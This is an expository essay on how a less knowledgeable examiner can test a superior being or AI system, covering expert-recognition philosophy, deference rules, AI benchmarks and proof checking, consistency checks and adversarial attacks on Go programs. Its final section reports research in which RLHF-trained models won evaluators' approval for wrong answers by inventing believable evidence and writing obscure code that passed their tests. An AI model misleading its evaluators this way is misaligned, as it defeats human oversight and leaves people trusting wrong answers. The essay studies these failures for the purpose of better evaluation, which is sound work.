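| Being picks B | (1,2) | (3,1) |

If the being can't predict the tester's choice, one player wants to switch at every outcome. From (4,3), the tester would switch to B, the being would follow, she would return to A, and the being would follow again. But if the being foresees her choice, it will pick the same letter as she does. She can then expect 3 from A and only 1 from B, so she picks A and the outcome is (4,3).

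A fairly poor predictor can achieve the same outcome as an omniscient player. If we treat the ranks as amounts of money and the being is right with probability $p$, A is worth $3p+2(1-p)$ to the tester and B is worth $p+4(1-p)$, so A is better when $p$ exceeds one half. If she values her best outcome at 9 instead of 4, the being has to be right more than about 78 per cent of the time. Brams and Kilgour use a game of the same class to explain how two governments that were not omniscient, those of the United States and the Soviet Union, settled the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

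### Assumed preferences and small games

Brams's results depend heavily on what he assumes the players want. He acknowledges this and invites readers to redo the analysis with other goals. If the being in the Revelation Game preferred to reveal itself to a person who believed, revelation and belief would be the best outcome for both, and the problem would disappear. In a review of *Superior Beings*, Vierling-Claassen (2008) makes a related point about Brams's Testing Game, in which God decides whether to test a person and the person decides whether to prepare. Brams applies the game both to God's command to Abraham to sacrifice Isaac and to everyday temptation. She thinks these tests are very different and that he should analyse them separately, with the preferences each religion would give the players.

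Crisman objects that Brams leaves out benevolence and love. *Game theory and belief in God* (2014) goes further and argues that no game between God and a human can succeed unless we give up the assumption that God is perfectly good. This is a serious objection to the games as accounts of the traditional God. It matters less to the tester, who doesn't know whether the being is good, but it gives her another reason to be careful, because a kind driver with no foresight might swerve in Chicken just to let her win.

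Brams returned to these questions in *Divine Games* (2018), which analyses stories from the Hebrew Bible, including those of Adam and Eve, Abraham and Job. He argues that if a superior being behaves just like an ordinary person, we can't know whether it exists and should keep an open mind. The tester already knows that something is answering her, so in her case the argument applies only to how much it knows.

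Open's *Playing with God*, a review of the book, complains that Brams weakens God's omniscience so that people can play against him. The reviewer doubts that game theory applies when one player knows everything, because the theory usually assumes that both players know the same facts about the game and know that they do. This objection seems too strong. In Chicken, the players need to know each other's preferences, and the tester needs to know that the being will foresee her choice. The being can know many other things without affecting the game. The reviewer also says that no human could match such a being's strategic skill, but in Chicken the tester needs no skill to beat it, because she can win by driving straight.

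The complaint about weakened omniscience is fairer. The publisher of *Divine Games* credits the being in Newcomb's problem with "near omniscience", but the being only has to predict whether someone will take one box or two. A game with more choices would require more foresight. If the tester could pick any of 1,048,576 numbers, predicting her pick once would take as much foresight as predicting her choices in 20 rounds of matching pennies. A being that could do this might still not know what she would do the next day.

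## Recognising an expert whose knowledge one cannot check

Most of what experts tell us comes with no proof and no sealed answer to check it against. A patient who asks whether a lump is harmless usually has to decide whether to believe the doctor before she can find out if he is right.

In Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. He is talking to Critias, who defines temperance as a "science of science", the knowledge of what one knows and doesn't know. A finite agent testing for omniscience would need to apply this knowledge to others. Socrates says that if people had this knowledge and could apply it to others, they would benefit greatly, because they would do only what they understood and leave the rest to those who knew how, so houses and cities would run without error.

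Socrates then argues that the science of science wouldn't give anyone this skill. We know health through medicine and harmony through music. Someone who had only the science of science could tell that a man knew something, but not that he knew about health. To find out whether he is a doctor, she would have to examine him on health and disease and judge whether what he says is true and what he does is right, which she can't do without knowing medicine. Only someone who knows a craft can therefore recognise others who know it.

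Recognising a good result is often easier than knowing how to produce it, just as checking the factors of a large number is easier than finding them. A patient who has no idea why a treatment works can still notice that she can walk again. So Socrates is wrong that nobody without medical knowledge can judge whether a doctor acts rightly. If he were right, only an omniscient being could recognise another one.

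Results can mislead. If 80 per cent of people with a certain fever recover within a week without treatment, a pretender who prescribes sugar will seem to cure 80 patients in 100. A layman can discover this without studying medicine, by counting how many untreated patients recover. Socrates's argument is stronger when only an expert could recognise the result. For example, a patient who feels well after an operation can't tell whether she needed it.

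Socrates later allows that the science of science might have the smaller benefit of helping people examine others on subjects they themselves have learnt. A chemist could test the being on chemistry, up to her own level.

### Five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no opinions by which to judge them. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The tester's task is harder if the being has no peers or credentials and its interests are unknown.

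An expert's argument usually depends on statements whose truth a novice can't judge, which Goldman calls esoteric. She may also be unable to tell whether they support the conclusion. But she can watch two experts debate. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more about the question. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

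The tester could arrange debates between the being and human specialists. If it won them all, she would learn that it argues better than they do. But a very intelligent being might also be good at defending false claims, in which case it would be about as likely to win whether its claims were true or false. She is safer relying on arguments she can follow herself.

Agreement between experts is good evidence only if they don't just copy each other. Suppose each of two experts would believe a certain claim with probability 80 per cent if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false. One expert's belief gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the claim. If the second expert judges independently and agrees, the ratio rises to 16. But if the second is a follower who believes whatever the first does, he will agree whether the claim is true or false, and the ratio stays at 4. A thousand such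 followers wouldn't change it. Goldman shows that the second expert, $Y$, adds something to the first, $X$, only if

$$P(Y\text{ agrees}\mid X\text{ believes it and it is true})>P(Y\text{ agrees}\mid X\text{ believes it and it is false}).$$

Someone who copies only 40 per cent of $X$'s beliefs also adds no evidence if he is as likely to copy the false ones as the true ones.

If the being has no peers, nobody can confirm what it alone knows. The tester could question copies of the being or pupils it had taught, but they might agree with it only because they share its beliefs or learned them from it. Human experts can confirm only the answers they already know, and the being may have learned those from their books.

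Credentials also depend on agreement. Goldman assumes that examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the examiners consider fundamental. If the examiners share a mistake, a candidate who shares it will do well. A panel of professors could examine the being, but Socrates's argument applies to them too. Without another way to check its answers, they could certify only that it knows as much as they do.

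To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows who paid for a report can allow for this bias, but will find it much harder to allow for one that a whole field shares.

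The tester can't assume that the being has no motive to mislead her just because she can't think of one. Suppose the being knows whether it will rain tomorrow, and she thinks rain and no rain equally likely. There is one chance in five that it wants to sell her an umbrella and will say "rain" whatever the weather. If it says "rain", she should give rain a probability of about 83 per cent. If it says "dry", she can be certain, because only an honest being would say that. If she instead doesn't know which answer would suit a dishonest being, and thinks either equally likely, she should give 90 per cent to whatever it says, even though it knows the weather.

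Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers even if she has no opinions about the subject. A statement is esoteric only from a particular standpoint, so she may be able to check it later. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will be able to tell.

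A novice who can't say what will fix her air conditioner can still feel the cold air once someone has fixed it. Many problems like this have too many possible solutions for luck to be a good explanation of success. A doctor has to pick one medicine from tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had countless sequences of steps to choose from. If someone repeatedly gets such things right, Goldman argues, the novice can infer that he has some special way of knowing, even if she has no idea what it is.

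This is a good answer to Socrates, and it applies to a being with no peers or credentials. Goldman also suggests that experts with proven records can vouch for people they have trained or assessed, but they could not do this for the being if it knew much more than they did. He admits that novices often can't get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the court to investigate an expert witness.

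The being might be careful only with questions that the tester can eventually check, so she should not tell it which answers she will check. As with the thousand locked boxes, she could ask it what lies buried at many sites and then dig at a few chosen at random. To trust the being on questions that nobody can ever check, she needs some reason to think that it answers them by the same method it used for the ones she checked.

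### When to adopt an expert's probability

Suppose its track record convinces the tester that the being is good at forecasting weather. If it gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, the simplest policy is for her to believe 70 per cent too. Philosophers call this rule Reflection and write it as

$$\pi(q\mid P(q)=x)=x.$$

$\pi$ stands for the agent's probabilities and $P$ for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. When she learns that the expert gives $q$ a probability of $x$, she gives $q$ the same probability. Adopting another agent's probability in this way is called deference.

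Deference can be a mistake even when the expert is calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80 per cent of the days when the tester's barometer is falling. A being that always says 50 per cent is calibrated, but if her barometer is falling and the being hasn't looked at a barometer, she should stay at 80 per cent. If the being has instead read her barometer, seen satellite pictures and reasoned well from both, its 50 per cent takes account of everything she knows, and she should adopt it. Deference is clearly reasonable when the being knows more than she does about the question and draws the right conclusions from what it knows.

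An omniscient being would give every truth a probability of 1. A being that sincerely gives a probability of 70 per cent to something that is already true or false isn't omniscient, but the tester may still be wise to defer to it.

Reflection leads to a contradiction when an expert is what philosophers call modest, meaning unsure that he deserves deference. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Suppose the best expert is only 70 per cent sure that he is the best expert. If the tester learns who the expert is and adopts all his opinions, she must be only 70 per cent sure that he is the expert, even though she has just learned that he is.

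Adam Elga and others have defended a revised rule, New Reflection, under which the tester adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that he was the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that she could then defer to somebody whose opinions always lean the wrong way. The table below recasts two of their examples as weather forecasts and adds a third. The tester starts with a 50 per cent probability of rain and knows how each forecaster's probability depends on what the weather will be.

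| Forecaster | Chance of rain given if it will rain | Chance of rain given if it will stay dry | If it chooses an even bet for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good guide | 90% | 20% | she always wins |
| Backward guide | 20% | 80% | she always loses |
| Timid guide | 60% | 40% | she always wins |

When the good guide says 90 per cent, she can be certain of rain, because it says 20 per cent before a dry day. She doesn't adopt its number, but she would gladly let it bet for her. The backward guide is equally informative, since its 20 per cent means certain rain, but she would be foolish to let it bet for her. New Reflection still allows her to defer to the backward guide because, if that guide learned what its own opinion was, it could work out the weather too. The timid guide comes from *Local trust*, a blog post on deferring to experts about one subject only.

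Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust:

$$E_\pi(X\mid E(X)\ge t)\ge t.$$

If the tester learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity $X$ is at least $t$, her own estimate should be at least $t$. It has been proved that she satisfies this rule for a quantity, and its counterpart for low estimates, exactly when she expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

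*Local trust* gives an example of trusting a forecaster without copying her. Alice always gives a chance of rain of 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent. When she says 75 per cent, the tester thinks the chance is 70. But if the tester learns only that Alice has said at least 75 per cent, the tester thinks the chance is 75. These figures are consistent if Alice's 100 per cent forecasts are always right and she says 75 per cent five times as often as 100, since $(5\times0.7+1)/6=0.75$. The tester would do better to let Alice bet for her than to bet without hearing the forecast, and better still to hear the forecast and correct it.

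*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account of deference to AI systems that outperform human experts. On such an account, a person weighs the system's verdict together with her other evidence. The article aims to avoid both blind deference, which could lead people to rely on systems with hidden errors, and a scepticism that would have them choose worse human judgements over better ones. The tester has a further reason to keep weighing her own evidence, because if she replaced all her opinions with the being's, she would have no way to notice its mistakes.

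Dorst and colleagues assume that the expert's probabilities will serve the tester's goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that if an agent's goals differ from the tester's, trusting its beliefs no longer implies that she should let it decide. For example, a burglar may know better than she does which locks are weak, but she shouldn't let him choose hers.

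### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

A weak chess player can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move. She can only guess the best move she can see herself, and she would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means for her to believe that Kasparov is the better player. He answers that she expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. He compares her to a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through a strange city, and who can predict that they will get there without being able to predict any of the turns.

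A predictable end isn't enough to show intelligence, as some readers pointed out. One noted that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, although we can't predict its bounces and gravity isn't intelligent. Another said that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without knowing when the heating will come on. Kasparov's case is different because he reaches his goal against strong players who are trying to stop him. As another reader observed, we could predict the pinball's end just by knowing how it behaves at each obstacle, while to predict Kasparov's win we have to know that he is trying to win.

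The tester can use this idea without understanding chess strategy. Suppose the being plays Mr G, and ignore draws. If it is only his equal, it will win half the games, and if it is much stronger, nine in ten. Ten wins in a row give a likelihood ratio in favour of the stronger player of

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10}\approx 357.$$

She only needs to recognise checkmate, not judge the moves. Checkmating Mr G is good evidence that the being is better at chess than he is, though it might still lose every game to a stronger opponent.

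The method works best when the tester knows what the being is trying to do. If it loses at chess, it may have wanted to please Mr G. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient, relative to a tester, if its strategy always achieves at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy she can think of. If such an agent makes a chess move that looks terrible, she should suspect that she has missed something. Taken too far, this reasoning would let her excuse every blunder as a good move she doesn't understand. If she knows the being is trying to win, she can check by seeing whether it does. But if she doesn't know its goals, almost anything it does could be the best way to achieve something, so its conduct can't show that it isn't efficient.

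### Errors the tester cannot foresee

Arbital has a similar standard for estimates. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you in some domain if you can't predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong. Share prices are an example. A price may turn out to have been far too high or too low, but most investors can't tell which beforehand.

An efficient being can therefore make large errors. Suppose it estimates the number of beans in each of many jars and is typically wrong by 300. If the tester can't say in advance whether a particular estimate is too high or too low, she can't improve on it. *Research update*, which is about methods of estimating mathematical quantities, proposes that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors, because it could correct any that it predicted.

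Efficiency can tell the tester something about jars that nobody has opened. Let $X$ be the number of beans, $P$ the being's estimate and $Y$ her own. If she expects the being's errors to average zero, whatever the two estimates are, then

$$E(X-Y)^2=E(X-P)^2+E(P-Y)^2.$$

Suppose she has learned from earlier jars that her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 500. On the new jars, her estimates and the being's typically differ by 400. Since $500^2=300^2+400^2$, the being's typical error is 300. She has learned how much more accurate it is than she is without counting any of the new beans.

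The size of the disagreement matters because a being that repeated her own estimates would also be efficient relative to her if she knew of no bias in them. She would then have no evidence that it knew more than she did. If the being's estimates differed wildly from hers because it was guessing, she could often predict that its highest estimates were too high, so it would not be efficient.

She still has to check some jars to find out whether the being is efficient. Before opening each of 100 jars, she could predict whether the being's estimate will be too high or too low. If she is right 65 times or more, she has probably found a bias, since she would do that well by luck in fewer than one in 500 such tests. If she is right about 50 times, she has found no bias, but a better tester might notice that the being always overestimates round jars. The less a tester knows about beans, the more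 easily an estimator will seem efficient to her. She also has to assume that the being's errors and her own follow the same patterns in the unopened jars as in the ones she opened.

If the being were omniscient and truthful, its estimates would have no errors, so they would typically differ from the agent's by her own typical error of 500 beans. If it were typically wrong by one bean, they would typically differ by about 499.999. She would have to know the size of her own errors extremely precisely to tell the two cases apart.

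## Artificial systems whose answers can still be checked

Examiners can often check an artificial system's answers in mathematics, programming and board games even when the system is better at the subject than they are. By 2026 the strongest systems were answering nearly every question correctly on some of the hardest tests, which left examiners unsure how much harder the questions needed to be.

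### Test ceilings

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. For OpenAI's o3, the horizon was about 110 minutes.

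METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long. After METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more.

A simplified example shows why long tasks matter. Suppose a system's odds of completing a task equal its horizon divided by the task's length, so the odds are even when the task is as long as the horizon. The ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours.

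| Time horizon | Chance of completing all ten tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.1% |
| 100 hours | 23% |
| 1,000 hours | 85% |
| 10,000 hours | 98% |

If a system completes all ten, its horizon is almost certainly more than 16 hours. But a system with a horizon of 10,000 hours is only 1.15 times as likely to complete all ten as one with a horizon of 1,000 hours. The test has a ceiling, a level of ability above which every candidate gets practically the same score, so a full score gives only a lower limit on the candidate's ability.

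The task lengths are also uncertain. If METR lists a four-hour task as taking 16 hours, a system that completes it gets too much credit. METR (2026) later estimated that correcting for such errors could reduce the best systems' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though the true figure might be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent on Tier 4. Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026, and OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its newer model, Astra, scored 98 per cent. A better model could score at most two percentage points higher, even if it could solve problems that Astra never would.

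A high score might also come from having seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, when Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25 per cent of those problems and 55 per cent of the 20 Epoch kept back, the reverse of what one would expect if it had memorised solutions. Epoch didn't consider the difference statistically significant, and the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty.

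### Problems that nobody has solved

An examiner can test for greater ability by setting problems that nobody has solved, provided she knows they are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, pointed out that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Scientific American describes a similar case, in which Google's Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had solved an Erdős problem without anyone realising it. Both systems had access to answers that experts had missed, so they didn't need to work them out.

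Bloom then helped design a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from the 652 unsolved problems on his site for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The system has no internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

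According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by 29 October 2026 Epoch had tested no model with a published knowledge cutoff later than June, and all the known solutions appeared after June. A model that solved one of the problems therefore could not have been recalling a known answer. It might, in principle, have found a published answer that nobody had noticed, like the remark from 1981, but this is less likely here because mathematicians have studied most of these problems closely for decades. A solution may still largely rearrange known methods, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need a long time to decide how much of it is new.

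Each of five models had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

One of the three extra problems dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The powers of two are an example, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different totals, counting 0 for the empty selection. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give 16, and their largest is smaller than 8. Erdős conjectured that with $n$ numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest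 number can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes.

If a system had only said "false" about this conjecture, the examiner would have learned little. A guesser has an even chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, so a right answer would give a likelihood ratio of only 2, even after someone had settled the conjecture. A valid proof is much stronger evidence of ability, because guessing would almost never produce one. It also lets the examiner verify the answer herself.

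Failures are weaker evidence. Astra solved two of the problems in only one attempt out of three, so a single attempt at each would probably have produced at least one failure. A system may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model solved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

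By 29 October, Epoch had counted solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, including solutions by people and other AI systems. Many came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Examiners testing later models with the set will have to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends, so the test will shrink as systems improve.

Other examiners have used problems they had already solved. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed questions from their own research, whose short proofs they had never published. This works like the tester's sealed card, because the examiners know the answer and the system doesn't have access to it. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, when the organisers tried four AI systems on ten such problems, at least one system passed on seven. Thirty referees had to mark the 39 submissions by hand. The test also can't show whether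 a system can solve problems that people can't, since it includes only problems that people can solve.

Some unsolved problems need no written proof because the answer is an object that a program can check, such as a graph with a certain property. Epoch AI has a separate collection of these. A system can't solve a problem if no such object exists, which Epoch estimates is the case for between 10 and 40 per cent of them. The checking programs can also be wrong, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that a solution counts in the headline results only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

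### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, tests whether each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. In the Erdős test, a program called Comparator also guards against cheating by checking that the system has proved exactly the statement it was given, without adding an axiom or changing a definition. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

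Interactive proofs protect a verifier only if the prover can't foresee her coin tosses. Lean doesn't toss coins, so foresight wouldn't help a being fake a proof. But the examiner has to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which Comparator runs. Epoch acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs, but expects that they will very rarely cause it to accept a false proof. That seems reasonable for the systems Epoch has tested. An omniscient being would know about every bug in Lean, including those its programmers have missed, so the examiner should perhaps have a second, independently written program check any important proof.

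People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture in Lean but forgets to say that it applies only to even numbers above 2. A system could disprove the faulty statement at once, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would correctly accept this disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain open.

One Erdős problem refers to the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, while it remained open under a third. Bloom checked the formal statements in his own test, but when Epoch announced the test, it warned that some of them might contain errors.

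Proof checking can leave much of an AI system's mathematics unverified. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

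A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But a result without a Lean proof isn't necessarily wrong, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the release to be correct or repairable.

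A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A Lean check also doesn't guarantee the argument in the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean never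 checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that the published claim is narrower than the one OpenAI announced.

A proof checker also cannot establish how a system found a proof. If a mathematician gave the system a crucial hint, the proof is just as valid but is weaker evidence of what the system can do alone. OpenAI says it produced nearly all the October papers by giving one AI agent a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. He has also asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

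### Catching contradictions

Many questions have no answer key and no proof that a computer could check. An examiner can still ask related questions and see whether the answers contradict one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this method for systems whose decisions people may be unable to judge.

Suppose a system gives a 70 per cent chance that it will rain on Tuesday and, when the examiner asks separately, a 40 per cent chance that it won't. These should add up to 100 per cent, so at least one is wrong. If the true chance of rain is $p$, the two errors satisfy

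$$|0.7-p|+|0.4-(1-p)|\ge 0.1.$$

Whatever the true chance, the errors add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one of the forecasts is off by 5 or more. The examiner learns this before Tuesday, without knowing anything about the weather.

Fluri and his colleagues tried the method on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. They found that a strong chess program sometimes gave opposite assessments of two positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, although a record can only stay the same or improve. An AI judge refused a defendant bail, but granted it after the researchers added a serious crime to his criminal history. A person without expertise in chess or law can see that something went wrong in each case.

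An inconsistent system may still be much better than its examiner. A chess program that contradicts itself about a few positions can beat any human player. The contradictions show only that it isn't always right, and without further evidence the examiner can't tell which of two conflicting answers is wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) measures contradictions between forecasts by how much money a trader could make from them. Its example is a forecaster that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the same presidential election. Suppose the forecaster will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the Democrats win, and 60p for another worth £1 if the Republicans win. A trader who sells it both tickets receives £1.20 and pays out at most £1, so she is certain to make at least 20p.

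The researchers could calculate this measure immediately, but could calculate accuracy scores only after the events. They found that forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores. However, removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. When the researchers adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove some kinds of contradiction, it did better on the checks for those kinds, but its accuracy and its results on other checks didn't improve.

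Consistent answers can easily be false. A novelist who keeps careful notes could answer thousands of questions about an imaginary country without contradicting herself. A forecaster that gives rain and no rain a 50 per cent chance each is consistent even if it has no information about the weather. If a chess program misjudges a position and its mirror image in the same way, comparing the two evaluations will not reveal the error.

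A system that recognised two questions as related could adjust its second answer to fit the first. The examiner can make this harder by putting each question to a separate copy that shares no memory with the other, like the two provers in separate rooms. This is easier with software than with people. But copies that share a false belief will still give consistent answers.

### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

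A program with a long record of victories can still have a serious weakness, as researchers discovered with the game of Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Programs have been beating top professionals since 2016, and KataGo is one of the strongest of these programs.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was not good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it easily. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the new program's groups, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the stones, although a competent human player would have noticed the danger.

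People could learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs.

The three players can't be ranked in a single order, because KataGo beats an ordinary amateur, the amateur beats the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. A tester who rated KataGo on its games with strong professionals would expect it to beat the attacking program easily, but those professionals rarely if ever created the position it handled badly. She could watch a thousand normal games and see no sign of the weakness. Those games would justify concluding that KataGo was better than any professional at normal play, but not that it understood everything about Go that an amateur does.

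The obvious repair was to train KataGo on the positions it had been losing. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training KataGo against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of games against the version trained on known positions, 81 per cent against the version trained against a series of attackers, and 78 per cent against the version with a different network.

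Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. This suggests that the extra training taught KataGo to handle particular examples but not the general principle that a ring of stones is in danger if the opponent can surround it. These three repairs were not enough, though another might work.

The researchers found the weakness by having their attacking program play a fixed copy of KataGo an enormous number of times. A tester who can ask the being only a limited number of questions couldn't search as thoroughly, and the being might change how it plays after its first defeat. Even if she searched that thoroughly and found nothing, a better attacker might still succeed.

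## Artificial systems whose answers human judges cannot check

An examiner can check a proof or the result of a chess game without being as skilled as the system that produced it. But people also ask AI systems whether a contract is fair or what a long report implies, and then someone who knows less than the system has to decide whether to accept the answer. The more often that person approves wrong answers, the weaker their approval is as evidence that an answer is right.

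Researchers study how human judges handle answers they can't check by using questions that the researchers can mark themselves, such as questions about a story the judges haven't read. The results apply to questions that nobody can mark only if judges behave in much the same way on those questions.

### Wrong answers that win approval

Developers commonly train language models, the systems behind chatbots, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that this program rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

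The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run it on their own test cases. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train on, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests that evaluators usually wrote.

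| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, trained on ratings of general chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. In the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing.

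Even if those evaluators approved every right answer, their approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1/0.41, or about 2.4, before training and 1/0.651, or about 1.5, after it. If they rejected some right answers, both factors were lower.

When the trained model defended a wrong answer, it invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less than the untrained model did. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but its faults were easier to see.

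When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Evaluators with a whole day might also have caught many more errors.

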